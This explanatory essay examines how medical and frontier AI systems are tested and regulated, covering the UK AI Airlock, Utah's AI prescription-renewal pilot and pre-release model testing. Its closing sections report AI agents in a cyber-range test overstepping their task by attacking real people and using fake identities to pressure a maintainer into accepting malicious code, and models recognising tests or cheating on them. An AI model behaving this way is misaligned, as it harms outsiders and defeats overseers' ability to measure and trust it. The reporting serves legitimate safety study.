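| Eye2Gene | Predicts which gene causes an inherited eye disease | Workshop discussion |
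| Nu | Coaches patients on a weight-loss programme | Workshop discussion |

The MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the companies ran all the tests and analyses themselves. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, delegates at one of the Airlock's workshops worried that relying only on manufacturer-controlled tests could raise doubts about integrity and objectivity. They suggested that independent organisations keep the reference data.

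Some results from controlled tests were good. In the pilot, SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions from official clinical guidelines, gave no hallucinated answers to 436 questions, while a baseline model gave 23. By the 3/n rule, the upper 95% confidence limit for its hallucination rate on similar questions is about 0.7%. In a blinded test on 791 patients from Leeds, PANProfiler detected the DNA-repair defect in about 98% of affected cases and correctly ruled it out in about 94% of unaffected ones. However, it gave a definite answer in only 80% of cases, and its maker acknowledges that data from one site can't show how well it would work with other hospitals' scanners and patients.

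### One scribe in two settings

Clinicians in the UK were already using TORTUS, an AI scribe, before the trial. Its maker, TORTUS AI, had certified it as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, in which no outside body checks the manufacturer's monitoring. That classification assumes the scribe only documents consultations. The company wanted to know how often the scribe went beyond this by adding statements that could influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision.

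TORTUS has two safeguards. The first, the Shell, compares the draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites statements that the transcript doesn't support. The second, the Context Guardrail, screens any extra information the clinician types in. It is meant to block requests for things outside the scribe's purpose, such as treatment recommendations.

For the virtual test, the company used recordings and transcripts of simulated consultations, many of them with actors or medical students. It added typed text to every consultation to try to change the scribe's behaviour, such as a request for the patient's most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. The statistical analysis covered 100 consultations, with each safeguard on and off.

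For the real-world test, the company built a "shadow" system that reran real consultations in the background under the same four combinations of safeguards. The clinicians' own notes didn't change, and the company's staff neither saw nor stored the patients' data. This analysis covered 580 consultations.

To score a note, software split it into short passages and checked whether the consultation supported each one. A language model then assessed whether any unsupported passage could affect a clinical decision. A note with even one such passage counted as containing out-of-scope content.

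| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with out-of-scope content | Real notes with out-of-scope content |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Guardrail had a clear effect in the simulated consultations but no significant effect in the real ones. It had almost nothing to block in the real consultations, because clinicians typed in extra information in only 15% of them and rarely, if ever, tried to manipulate the scribe.

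The drop from 39% to 30% with the Guardrail alone seems to contradict this, but the company tested for significance on a different measure, the share of out-of-scope passages in each note, which barely changed (2.9% to 2.8%). The 30% may also be a misprint for 39%, because the standard deviation printed beside it is 0.49, which fits a rate of 39%. A rate of 30% would give 0.46.

The MHRA reports that the overall figure fell from about 39% of real notes to 20% with guardrails active. The drop came from the Shell, since the figure was 17% with the Shell alone. The difference between 17% and 20% could easily be chance.

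The Guardrail could still be useful. If one consultation in 1,000 contained a harmful instruction, a sample of 580 would have a 56% chance of containing none. The company argues that the Guardrail protects against an unlikely but potentially serious threat. The virtual test supports that claim, but it doesn't show how much the Guardrail improves notes on an ordinary day.

The MHRA correctly describes the Shell as consistently effective in both settings, but it was much more effective in the simulation. With both safeguards on, the share of unsupported passages in the simulated notes fell from 2.1% to 0.2%, a reduction of about nine-tenths. In a larger sample of 1,745 real consultations, it fell from 3.0% to 1.1%, a reduction of less than two-thirds. Out-of-scope content appeared in one in ten simulated notes and one in five real ones, so a hospital that relied on the simulation would have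 expected half as many affected notes as it found.

The simulation was harder for the scribe than real use in one way and easier in others. Every simulated consultation included text meant to change the scribe's behaviour, which is why it did worse there without safeguards. But the company acknowledges that the simulated conversations lacked the interruptions, background noise and confusion of real ones. They also focused heavily on infections, while heart conditions were the most common category in a week's sample of 53,681 real consultations. The study didn't measure how much each difference mattered.

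### What the 39% does and doesn't measure

The 39% counts errors equally regardless of their severity, so it is not a rate of dangerous notes. In one of the company's examples, from the virtual test, the scribe wrote that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which nobody had established. That could lead a doctor away from the right diagnosis. In another, the scribe recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician hadn't given. Both errors were in drafts, which clinicians have to review before they enter the record.

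The method also misses some errors. It compares the note with the transcript rather than the recording, so if the software transcribed a drug's name incorrectly, the wrong name would count as supported. The company excluded omissions from the study to keep the analysis manageable, although a missing allergy could be more dangerous than an invented sentence.

The judge was itself a language model. The privacy protections that made the shadow test possible also kept the company's clinicians from reading the real notes, so they couldn't check its judgments. When one model checks another, it will miss mistakes that come from a blind spot they share. The pilot had already produced a warning about this risk, after Philips used one model to assess 4,000 synthetic radiology reports written by another.

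Comparisons between the settings are more reliable than the absolute rates because the same judge scored all the notes. But the results may overstate how well the Shell works, since the Shell and the scoring method check for unsupported statements in much the same way.

The company had an interest in a good result, but it published findings that don't help it sell the product. It reported that one safeguard had no significant effect in routine use, and that the scribe's behaviour could put it in a higher-risk class. It did not say what rate of out-of-scope content should lead regulators to reclassify a scribe, so the 20% can't be judged a pass or a fail.

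### Do clinicians check less as they come to trust a product?

The scribe still makes errors with both safeguards on, and catching them depends largely on the clinicians who review its drafts. Delegates at the Airlock's workshops feared that clinicians would check less carefully as a product proved reliable. The MHRA made this one of its main conclusions and warned against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control.

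The concern is plausible. Suppose an AI scribe makes ten dangerous errors in 1,000 notes and doctors miss 10% of them, so one gets through. An update then halves the errors to five, but doctors trust the scribe more and miss 25% of them. On average, 1.25 errors now get through, so patients are slightly worse off than before the update.

But nobody in the second phase measured whether users checked the tools' output less over time. The shadow test of TORTUS couldn't measure this because no clinician reviewed the notes it produced. NHS England planned to look for over-reliance on Safe Summarisation but ran out of time and had no established users to study.

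The nearest thing to a measurement of over-reliance comes from the sandbox's pilot. Newton's Tree, a company whose FAMOS system monitors medical AI in hospitals, reviewed 180 reports at two sites and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. The MHRA lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience as contributing factors. The finding shows that over-reliance can occur in a working hospital, but not that it grows as clinicians get used to a product.

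Workshop delegates suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each draft and how much of it they change. This data is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because fewer edits could mean that clinicians are paying less attention or that the drafts have improved. A better test would be to insert known errors into practice drafts and count how many of them clinicians catch, first when they are new to the scribe and again after six months. The practice drafts would have to stay out of patients' records.

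Some members of the Airlock's expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy themselves. A fair trial would therefore score notes written with and without an AI scribe in the same way, which the TORTUS study didn't do.

### Octopath's unstable accuracy and DeepX's missing skin tones

At a workshop, delegates considered a version of Octopath, which is still for research use only. Its average sensitivity was about 91%, meaning that it detected about 91% of what it was meant to detect, but this varied notably from week to week. The presenters attributed the variation to changes in the patient population. University College London, which wrote the case study, calls this a "simulation of population drift", so it was not a finding from a hospital.

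It is still useful as an illustration. A product that has to reach 90% sensitivity would pass with an average of 91%, even if it alternated weekly between 97% and 85%. Patients in the weeks at 85% would face five times the risk of a missed finding. But weekly figures also vary by chance. With 50 positive cases a week, a product with a constant sensitivity of 91% would typically score about four percentage points above or below that. Hospitals would need enough cases, or enough weeks, to distinguish a real change from chance.

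According to the workshop material, Octopath found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and a chemical stain suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If testers treat the pathologists' count as the truth, they will mark those correct detections as false alarms. Eye2Gene's predictions are even harder to check, because genetic tests are inconclusive for more than 40% of patients with the diseases it covers. For those patients, even careful monitoring after release can't establish whether the prediction was right.

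DeepX Health asked what a company should do if monitoring shows that its skin-cancer software works less well on skin tones that are rare in its UK data. An overall score can hide such a gap. If the software were right for only 70% of a group that makes up one in twenty patients, and for 92% of everyone else, its overall accuracy would still be about 91%.

The discussion used hypothetical scenarios rather than a live system, and the published case study gives no accuracy figures by skin tone. Delegates were open to using foreign data where British data were too scarce, if the foreign data were representative. They were more willing to use synthetic images to check a model than to retrain it. They discussed how a company could show that an update that helps one group doesn't harm another, but didn't agree on a standard approach. The workshop also raised the problem, not limited to skin tone,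 that training data often come from patients whom clinicians have already triaged, so software that moves into pharmacies will be used on kinds of patients it has never been tested on.

### Two readings of the results

Supporters of sandboxes can fairly claim the TORTUS case as a success. The company built its shadow system during the Airlock project, used it to find that a safeguard made far less difference in practice than in the laboratory, and allowed the regulator to publish the result. Laboratory testing alone would have given hospitals too favourable a picture of the scribe with its safeguards on.

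The regulator, the MHRA, concludes, "Real-world performance is not sufficiently replicated or represented by controlled testing alone." Among the second-phase products, the measured evidence for this comes mainly from one scribe, but it is consistent with the evidence on driving simulators and robots. The conclusion applies to much of the Airlock's own work, since two of its three settings are a workshop and a test on controlled data.

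The second reading matters more for safety before deployment. TORTUS was already in clinics, so the company had hundreds of real consultations to rerun. A new product wouldn't have these. Its maker could run it silently in a few volunteer clinics before release, which is probably the most useful practice for other sandboxes to copy. But the doctor doesn't read the note in a silent test, so the test can't show which errors reach patients.

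The MHRA recommends that manufacturers test under real conditions wherever feasible and plan from the start to monitor whatever those tests can't determine. For TORTUS, that would have meant writing down, before the virtual test, the assumptions that hostile instructions would be typed and speech would be clear. The recommendations are not binding, and the MHRA states that the report is not formal guidance.

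### What the independent evaluation found

The MHRA hired Woodnewton, a research agency, to evaluate the second phase through participant interviews, a survey and observation of some of the activities. It found that participants were very satisfied with the programme, particularly with the chance for companies and regulators to talk openly. The workshops were popular, although some participants found them too theoretical, unevenly run or dominated by people who knew the regulations best.

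Participants also wanted less paperwork, clearer terminology and more technical AI expertise within the programme. The Airlock's technical experts said testing should last six to 12 months, but the companies had about five months for testing and one for analysis. The shorter period may help explain why NHS England's over-reliance test went unfinished.

The most consistent complaint was that the Airlock had not yet led to clear guidance for the whole sector. One participant said the "real value" would come when its lessons became guidance and regulation. Making that happen is now one aim of a third phase, funded until 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

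Woodnewton collected evidence on how well the programme ran and what participants thought of it. None of the evaluation's three core objectives was to find out whether the seven products became safer, and participants can be satisfied with a sandbox that leaves their products unchanged.

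## What happens when a sandbox waives rules and tests on real patients?

None of the Airlock's tests affected a patient's care. In Utah, an AI system handles requests from real patients who are running out of medicine, and the state has suspended some rules that reserve this work for licensed professionals. A trial like this can show what happens to patients, but they give up some protection while it runs. Whether the results justify that loss of protection depends on what the trial measures.

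Utah runs such trials under regulatory mitigation agreements. The state waives or adjusts specific rules for one company, which in return accepts safeguards and reports its results. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two earlier agreements, one with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and one with Dentacor for help in diagnosing dental conditions. State officials call the later agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system can legally take part in medical decisions about renewing prescriptions.

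Zach Boyd, who directs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulation tends to move slowly and that he wanted companies to be able to proceed without waiting years for the government.

### What Utah waived

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025, although it is still published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The division promises not to take action over unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The AI is also exempt from telehealth providers' duty to keep medical records and make them available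 to patients.

Other state laws still apply, including those on privacy and cybersecurity, and so does federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think that includes Doctronic's system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the agency said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

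Patients also keep the right to sue. But when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) reviewed Doctronic's terms of service, it found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In a memo of 6 May, four months after the service opened to patients, the office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

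### From full review to sampling

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If all seems well, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a doctor, a step the agreement calls escalation. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug such as an opioid. The original list of medicines eligible for renewal had 192 entries.

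Schedule B of the agreement sets out how human review will shrink:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

For the first phase, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Doctronic required physicians to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. That would mean 2,250 prescriptions across the nine classes on the list of medicines. Schedule B refers only to the first 250 patients. Doctronic could review more, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to.

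If 250 patients each renewed one medicine in the first phase, the average medicine on the list would be renewed 1.3 times, with some renewed often and many not at all. With no failures, the results would support an upper limit of 1.2% on the overall failure rate, but they would provide almost no evidence about the five medicines on the list that prevent blood clots, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding.

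Schedule B also lists the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing thresholds. Outsiders can't tell whether 85% agreement would be enough to move to the second phase, or whether one dangerous renewal would prevent that move. State officials have written that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", which leaves the decision to their judgement.

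The second phase may also have become less strict. Under Schedule B, physicians check every case in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10%. The article may be wrong, or it may describe a change, since the office's director can amend the plan in writing.

In the third phase, a rare error could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one out of 1,000. Physicians who review 10% of renewals would come across a mistake every five months on average. If they review 5%, it would take ten months. This assumes that they recognise the mistake.

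### The first five months

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. All of them come from the first phase, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Applied to 1,000 imaginary requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

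| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
| AI escalated the request | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

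The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case and usually thought the renewal was appropriate anyway. The third published figure, 97%, is the share of recommendations that at least one of the two physicians accepted.

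That figure is easy to misread because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the accepted renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted only 86% of the AI's recommendations. Of the two published figures, 91% is the fairer measure of whether the AI can work alone. The 97% mostly shows that physicians differ about how much information they need.

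The state makes a similar point in the AI's favour in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This standard is sensible because no system could match several physicians who disagree among themselves. But an AI could meet it and still make worse mistakes than physicians do.

In about 3% of the AI's recommendations, neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information available. Without prior review, those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. They weren't necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic's analyses of disagreements rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". It also reports that, about three months into the pilot, nobody had told the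 office of a serious safety incident. But a physician was approving every renewal at the time, so the record mostly reflects the AI and the physician together.

Physicians considered 69% of the AI's escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. The office wrote that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the earlier agreement rates will apply to a more cautious version than the one patients are using.

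### What agreement leaves unmeasured

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription but doesn't mention it. The AI recommends renewal, and a physician who reads the same answers agrees. The case counts as a success, although the medicine could now cause a dangerous bleed. Even if this happened to one patient in 50, the agreement rate wouldn't change.

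To find such cases, someone would have to look beyond the conversation. A physician who hadn't seen the AI's questions or recommendation could interview a random sample of patents or check their full medical records. According to the office's May memo, Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, whereas a health record may also contain kidney function, blood pressure, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The office concedes that this information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's medicines are for.

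Even so, the office decided not to require access to health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse both why. The office argued that a requirement could limit access to the service, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might have no useful record to share. It also argued that the list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This second argument is hard to reconcile with the same memo's proposals that patients on three anti-clotting drugs have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test within 30 days of their first renewal.

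In its June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The college wanted evaluators to find out whether the tool misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Doctronic's reviewers were checking recommendations that the AI had already made, so some of their agreement may reflect this bias. The office could test for this by planting invented requests that ought to be refused.

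The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. The company's own scientists wrote the study and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, nobody had independently reviewed it. It also tested whether the AI could diagnose a new complaint, not whether it could notice that an old prescription no longer suits a patient. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch.

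### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started, even though Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its performance results with the board. On 20 April 2026, the board called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

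The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet safety benchmarks. They also noted that only 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals.

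The state had the better case on the immediate danger, because a physician was checking each renewal and suspending the pilot would have prevented little harm. But the board was also worried about the later phases, and the first phase can't show whether they would be safe, because it tests a physician assisted by AI. The state's promise to consult the board on future pilots also didn't explain why it had left the board out of this one. Alan Smith, the board's chairman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that members "were essentially told" the pilot was going ahead and that they had no say in it.

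Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, told the same paper that the resistance came mainly from doctors and other health workers who feared for their livelihoods. Those workers do have a financial interest, as does Doctronic, but that doesn't make the board's medical points wrong. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticised particular drugs in public, the office proposed asking patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. It also proposed taking flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, off the list, and the drug was removed.

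Outside criticism seems to have improved the pilot in other ways too. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. By the summer, the state had published the five-month results, commissioned an independent review and set up a joint working group with the board.

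Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and it is unclear whether it has moved on since. If the delay was because it hadn't yet reached 250 patients, the next 1,000 would take more than two years at the same pace. The agreement can last at most two years, since it runs for 12 months from the final signature on 24 October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

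Meanwhile, Utah has approved harder tasks. In October 2026 it authorised three more pilots in which AI could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In one, Nolla Health's AI will write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription is harder to get right than a renewal because no clinician has already decided that the patient should have the drug. But the state appears to have learned something about oversight, as it brought in outside evaluators for this round (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

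### Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Other states are willing to waive rules for AI companies. Arizona, Delaware and Texas all have active sandboxes, and the law firm Hooper Lundy expects that they may see disputes like the one in Utah, because they haven't settled who oversees AI used in medical care.

Texas created its scheme in the AI law that took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can admit a company for up to 36 months, during which the attorney general and state agencies can't punish it for breaking the rules they have waived. The company has to report every quarter on how its system performs, how it is reducing risks and what consumers think of it. The state can't waive the law's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage people to harm themselves. Texas allows a longer trial than Utah and requires less frequent reports than the monthly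 ones Doctronic has to file.

The proposed SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would similarly let companies apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal regulations waived or modified. Companies would have to explain the risks and how they planned to reduce them. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

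Companies would still have to follow every law that hadn't been waived, so Cruz argues that this wouldn't be a free pass. But the waived rules might be the ones that protect the public. Two years could be a reasonable length for a trial, but a company that had operated under a waiver for ten would have built a business on it, and officials would find it hard to take the waiver away. If a decade of use hadn't shown whether a rule was necessary, the trial was probably a poor one. Supporters can reply that officials would have to approve each renewal, which gives them several chances to stop. Those chances would be much more useful if everyone knew beforehand which results would lead to a refusal.

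### When does a waiver buy evidence?

A waiver is worth having when the rule prevents people from learning something important. The first phase of the Doctronic pilot hardly needed one, because Doctronic could have run its AI on past renewal requests and compared its recommendations with physicians' decisions, much as TORTUS reran consultations in the background. That would have shown how often the AI agreed with physicians without sending any prescriptions to pharmacies. It wouldn't have shown how patients answer a chatbot's questions, but Doctronic could have tested that with volunteers whose own doctors still made the decisions.

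The waiver becomes necessary in the second phase, when renewals go out before a physician has seen them. This phase needs the strongest evidence because only then can anyone learn what happens to patients without that check, but the plan for collecting it is weak. Physicians will review 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, but there is no comparison group. Doctronic must report patient harm if it "becomes aware" of it, but a hospital that admits someone with a bleed may have no reason to contact the company.

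Utah could fix much of this by randomly choosing which eligible requests go straight to the pharmacy and which wait for a physician, then tracking both groups in hospital and pharmacy records. The trial would have to be larger than planned. If 2% of patients normally had a serious problem in the following months and the AI doubled that to 4%, the state would need about 1,140 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

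Careful physicians are arguably not the only fair comparison for the AI. In many practices, a clinician who doesn't know the patient approves renewals from a queue with little review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of some medicines without asking the prescriber. Other patients run out of their medicines. The office's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. An AI that made slightly more mistakes than a physician could still save lives if it kept enough people on their medicines.

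But that depends on who uses the service, which the pilot hasn't measured. The memo says that users select themselves in unknown ways, and the office's status page reports no robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits come in later phases. If most users could easily have seen their own doctor, the AI prevents few missed doses, and any extra mistakes are a net loss. Doctronic could ask each patient what they would have done otherwise, and the state could check pharmacy records for gaps in treatment before and after.

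Schedule B promises that patients will be told about the programme, consent to it and be able to ask for a physician at any point, so supporters can also say that patients accept the risk voluntarily. Before the AI deals with a request, Doctronic must tell patients that they are talking to an AI, how the company will use their data, and where they can complain. The required disclosures don't include which protections the state has suspended, how often physicians disagree with the AI, or whether a physician will see the renewal before the pharmacy does. Patients would most want to know the last of these, and the answer changes from one phase to the next.

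Even full disclosure would protect a patient less if they had two days of blood pressure tablets left and no appointment for a month. They may be right to take part, since the alternative could be worse, but their consent shows only that they preferred the trial to the alternatives. It doesn't make up for a trial that fails to record what happened to them afterwards.

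## Can testing before release cover general-purpose models and agents?

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions from a fixed list of medicines, so a tester can write down most of the ways it might go wrong. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The same model might summarise a lease for one customer and write software for another. It might also run as an agent, working through a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser. Its developer can't draw a representative sample of its uses before release, because customers haven't thought of many of them yet.

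Customers also alter what the developer tested by writing their own instructions and connecting the model to their own tools. Some faults appear only when particular tools are combined, and fifty tools make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 sets of three. An agent that can read email may be harmless until someone also gives it access to a bank account. A company that builds hiring software on someone else's model still has to test the finished product, however carefully the developer tested the model.

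Small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent that takes a harmful step once in 10,000 steps will take at least one in about 2% of 200-step tasks. Agents can now recreate complex computer programs that would take people weeks to recreate, according to the *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. A tester may have to review thousands of steps to judge one attempt at such a task.

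Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't show that it lacks one. If a model fails a dangerous task, testers know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. After release, someone may find better instructions that get the same model to complete the task.

Sometimes testers can't get a measurement at all. In June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried and failed to measure how long the model could work on software tasks without help, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay also cites the International AI Safety Report, a multinational review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which concluded that the gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify as safe keeps widening. If so, a given set of tests predicts less about how models will behave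 in use with each new generation.

### Who tests these models, and who can stop a launch

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to find risks in advanced models before they reach the public. It tests what models can do in areas such as hacking "under deliberately permissive conditions", according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. The testers may give a model access to the open internet and switch off some of its safety filters to find out the most it can do. AISI calls itself a "trusted testing partner" of the developers. The government founded it in 2023 as a research body, without a regulator's power to demand a model or block its release.

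The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which tests models by agreement with their developers. In a 2026 order, the president asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for the tests in August but hadn't published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much time the testers get or what they look for. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, argues that the country shouldn't accept the outputs of powerful AI on "institutional faith" alone.

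The centre's independence is also in doubt. By November it had apparently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes it as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*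 (2026), says the accord is still nonbinding. OpenAI says it would prefer mandatory national requirements that depend on what a model can do.

The EU has stronger legal powers than Britain or the US. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, such as help with chemical weapons or loss of control. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press's *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. But the Act doesn't require developers to get the Office's approval before a launch, and Britain and the US don't require approval from a government tester either.

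### A cyber test that reached real people

In a July 2026 evaluation, AISI set out to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. It asked agents to solve a security challenge on a range, such as retrieving a protected piece of data, and ran the task 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and the developers' filters against hacking were off.

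In ten runs, an agent went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it was trying to finish its task. A faulty prompt sometimes made the task seem impossible to finish within the rules, but in some runs an agent behaved this way even with all the instructions it needed.

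Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, and at that rate ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of revealing the fault. The results are much weaker evidence about the other five models. If those models had equal shares of the 44 runs, each had about nine, and nine clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 28%. The runs also weren't all independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

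AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, so that developers can deal with it before more capable models are widely used. This defence is fair, because AISI's own staff hadn't anticipated the behaviour and a list of written questions would probably not have revealed it.

Testers outside government have found faults too. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model and the tests, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Outsiders who see only a model's answers can't get that kind of assurance.

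Finding a fault in testing benefits the public only if the developer repairs it, and it can be hard to tell whether that has happened. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or awareness of the test.

### When a model recognises a test

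Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports such signs in that model. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety, because a model might behave differently when it takes a situation to be real.

Suppose a model oversteps in 20% of the runs it takes to be real, and never in a run it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 2%. If its successor is just as bad in real situations but recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, and the new model will look ten times safer.

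Repeating the same test would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. Testers would have to make the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or compare its results with what the model does after release. Under the lowest-grade rule for combining evidence, a claim about ordinary use can't be strong until someone has made that comparison.

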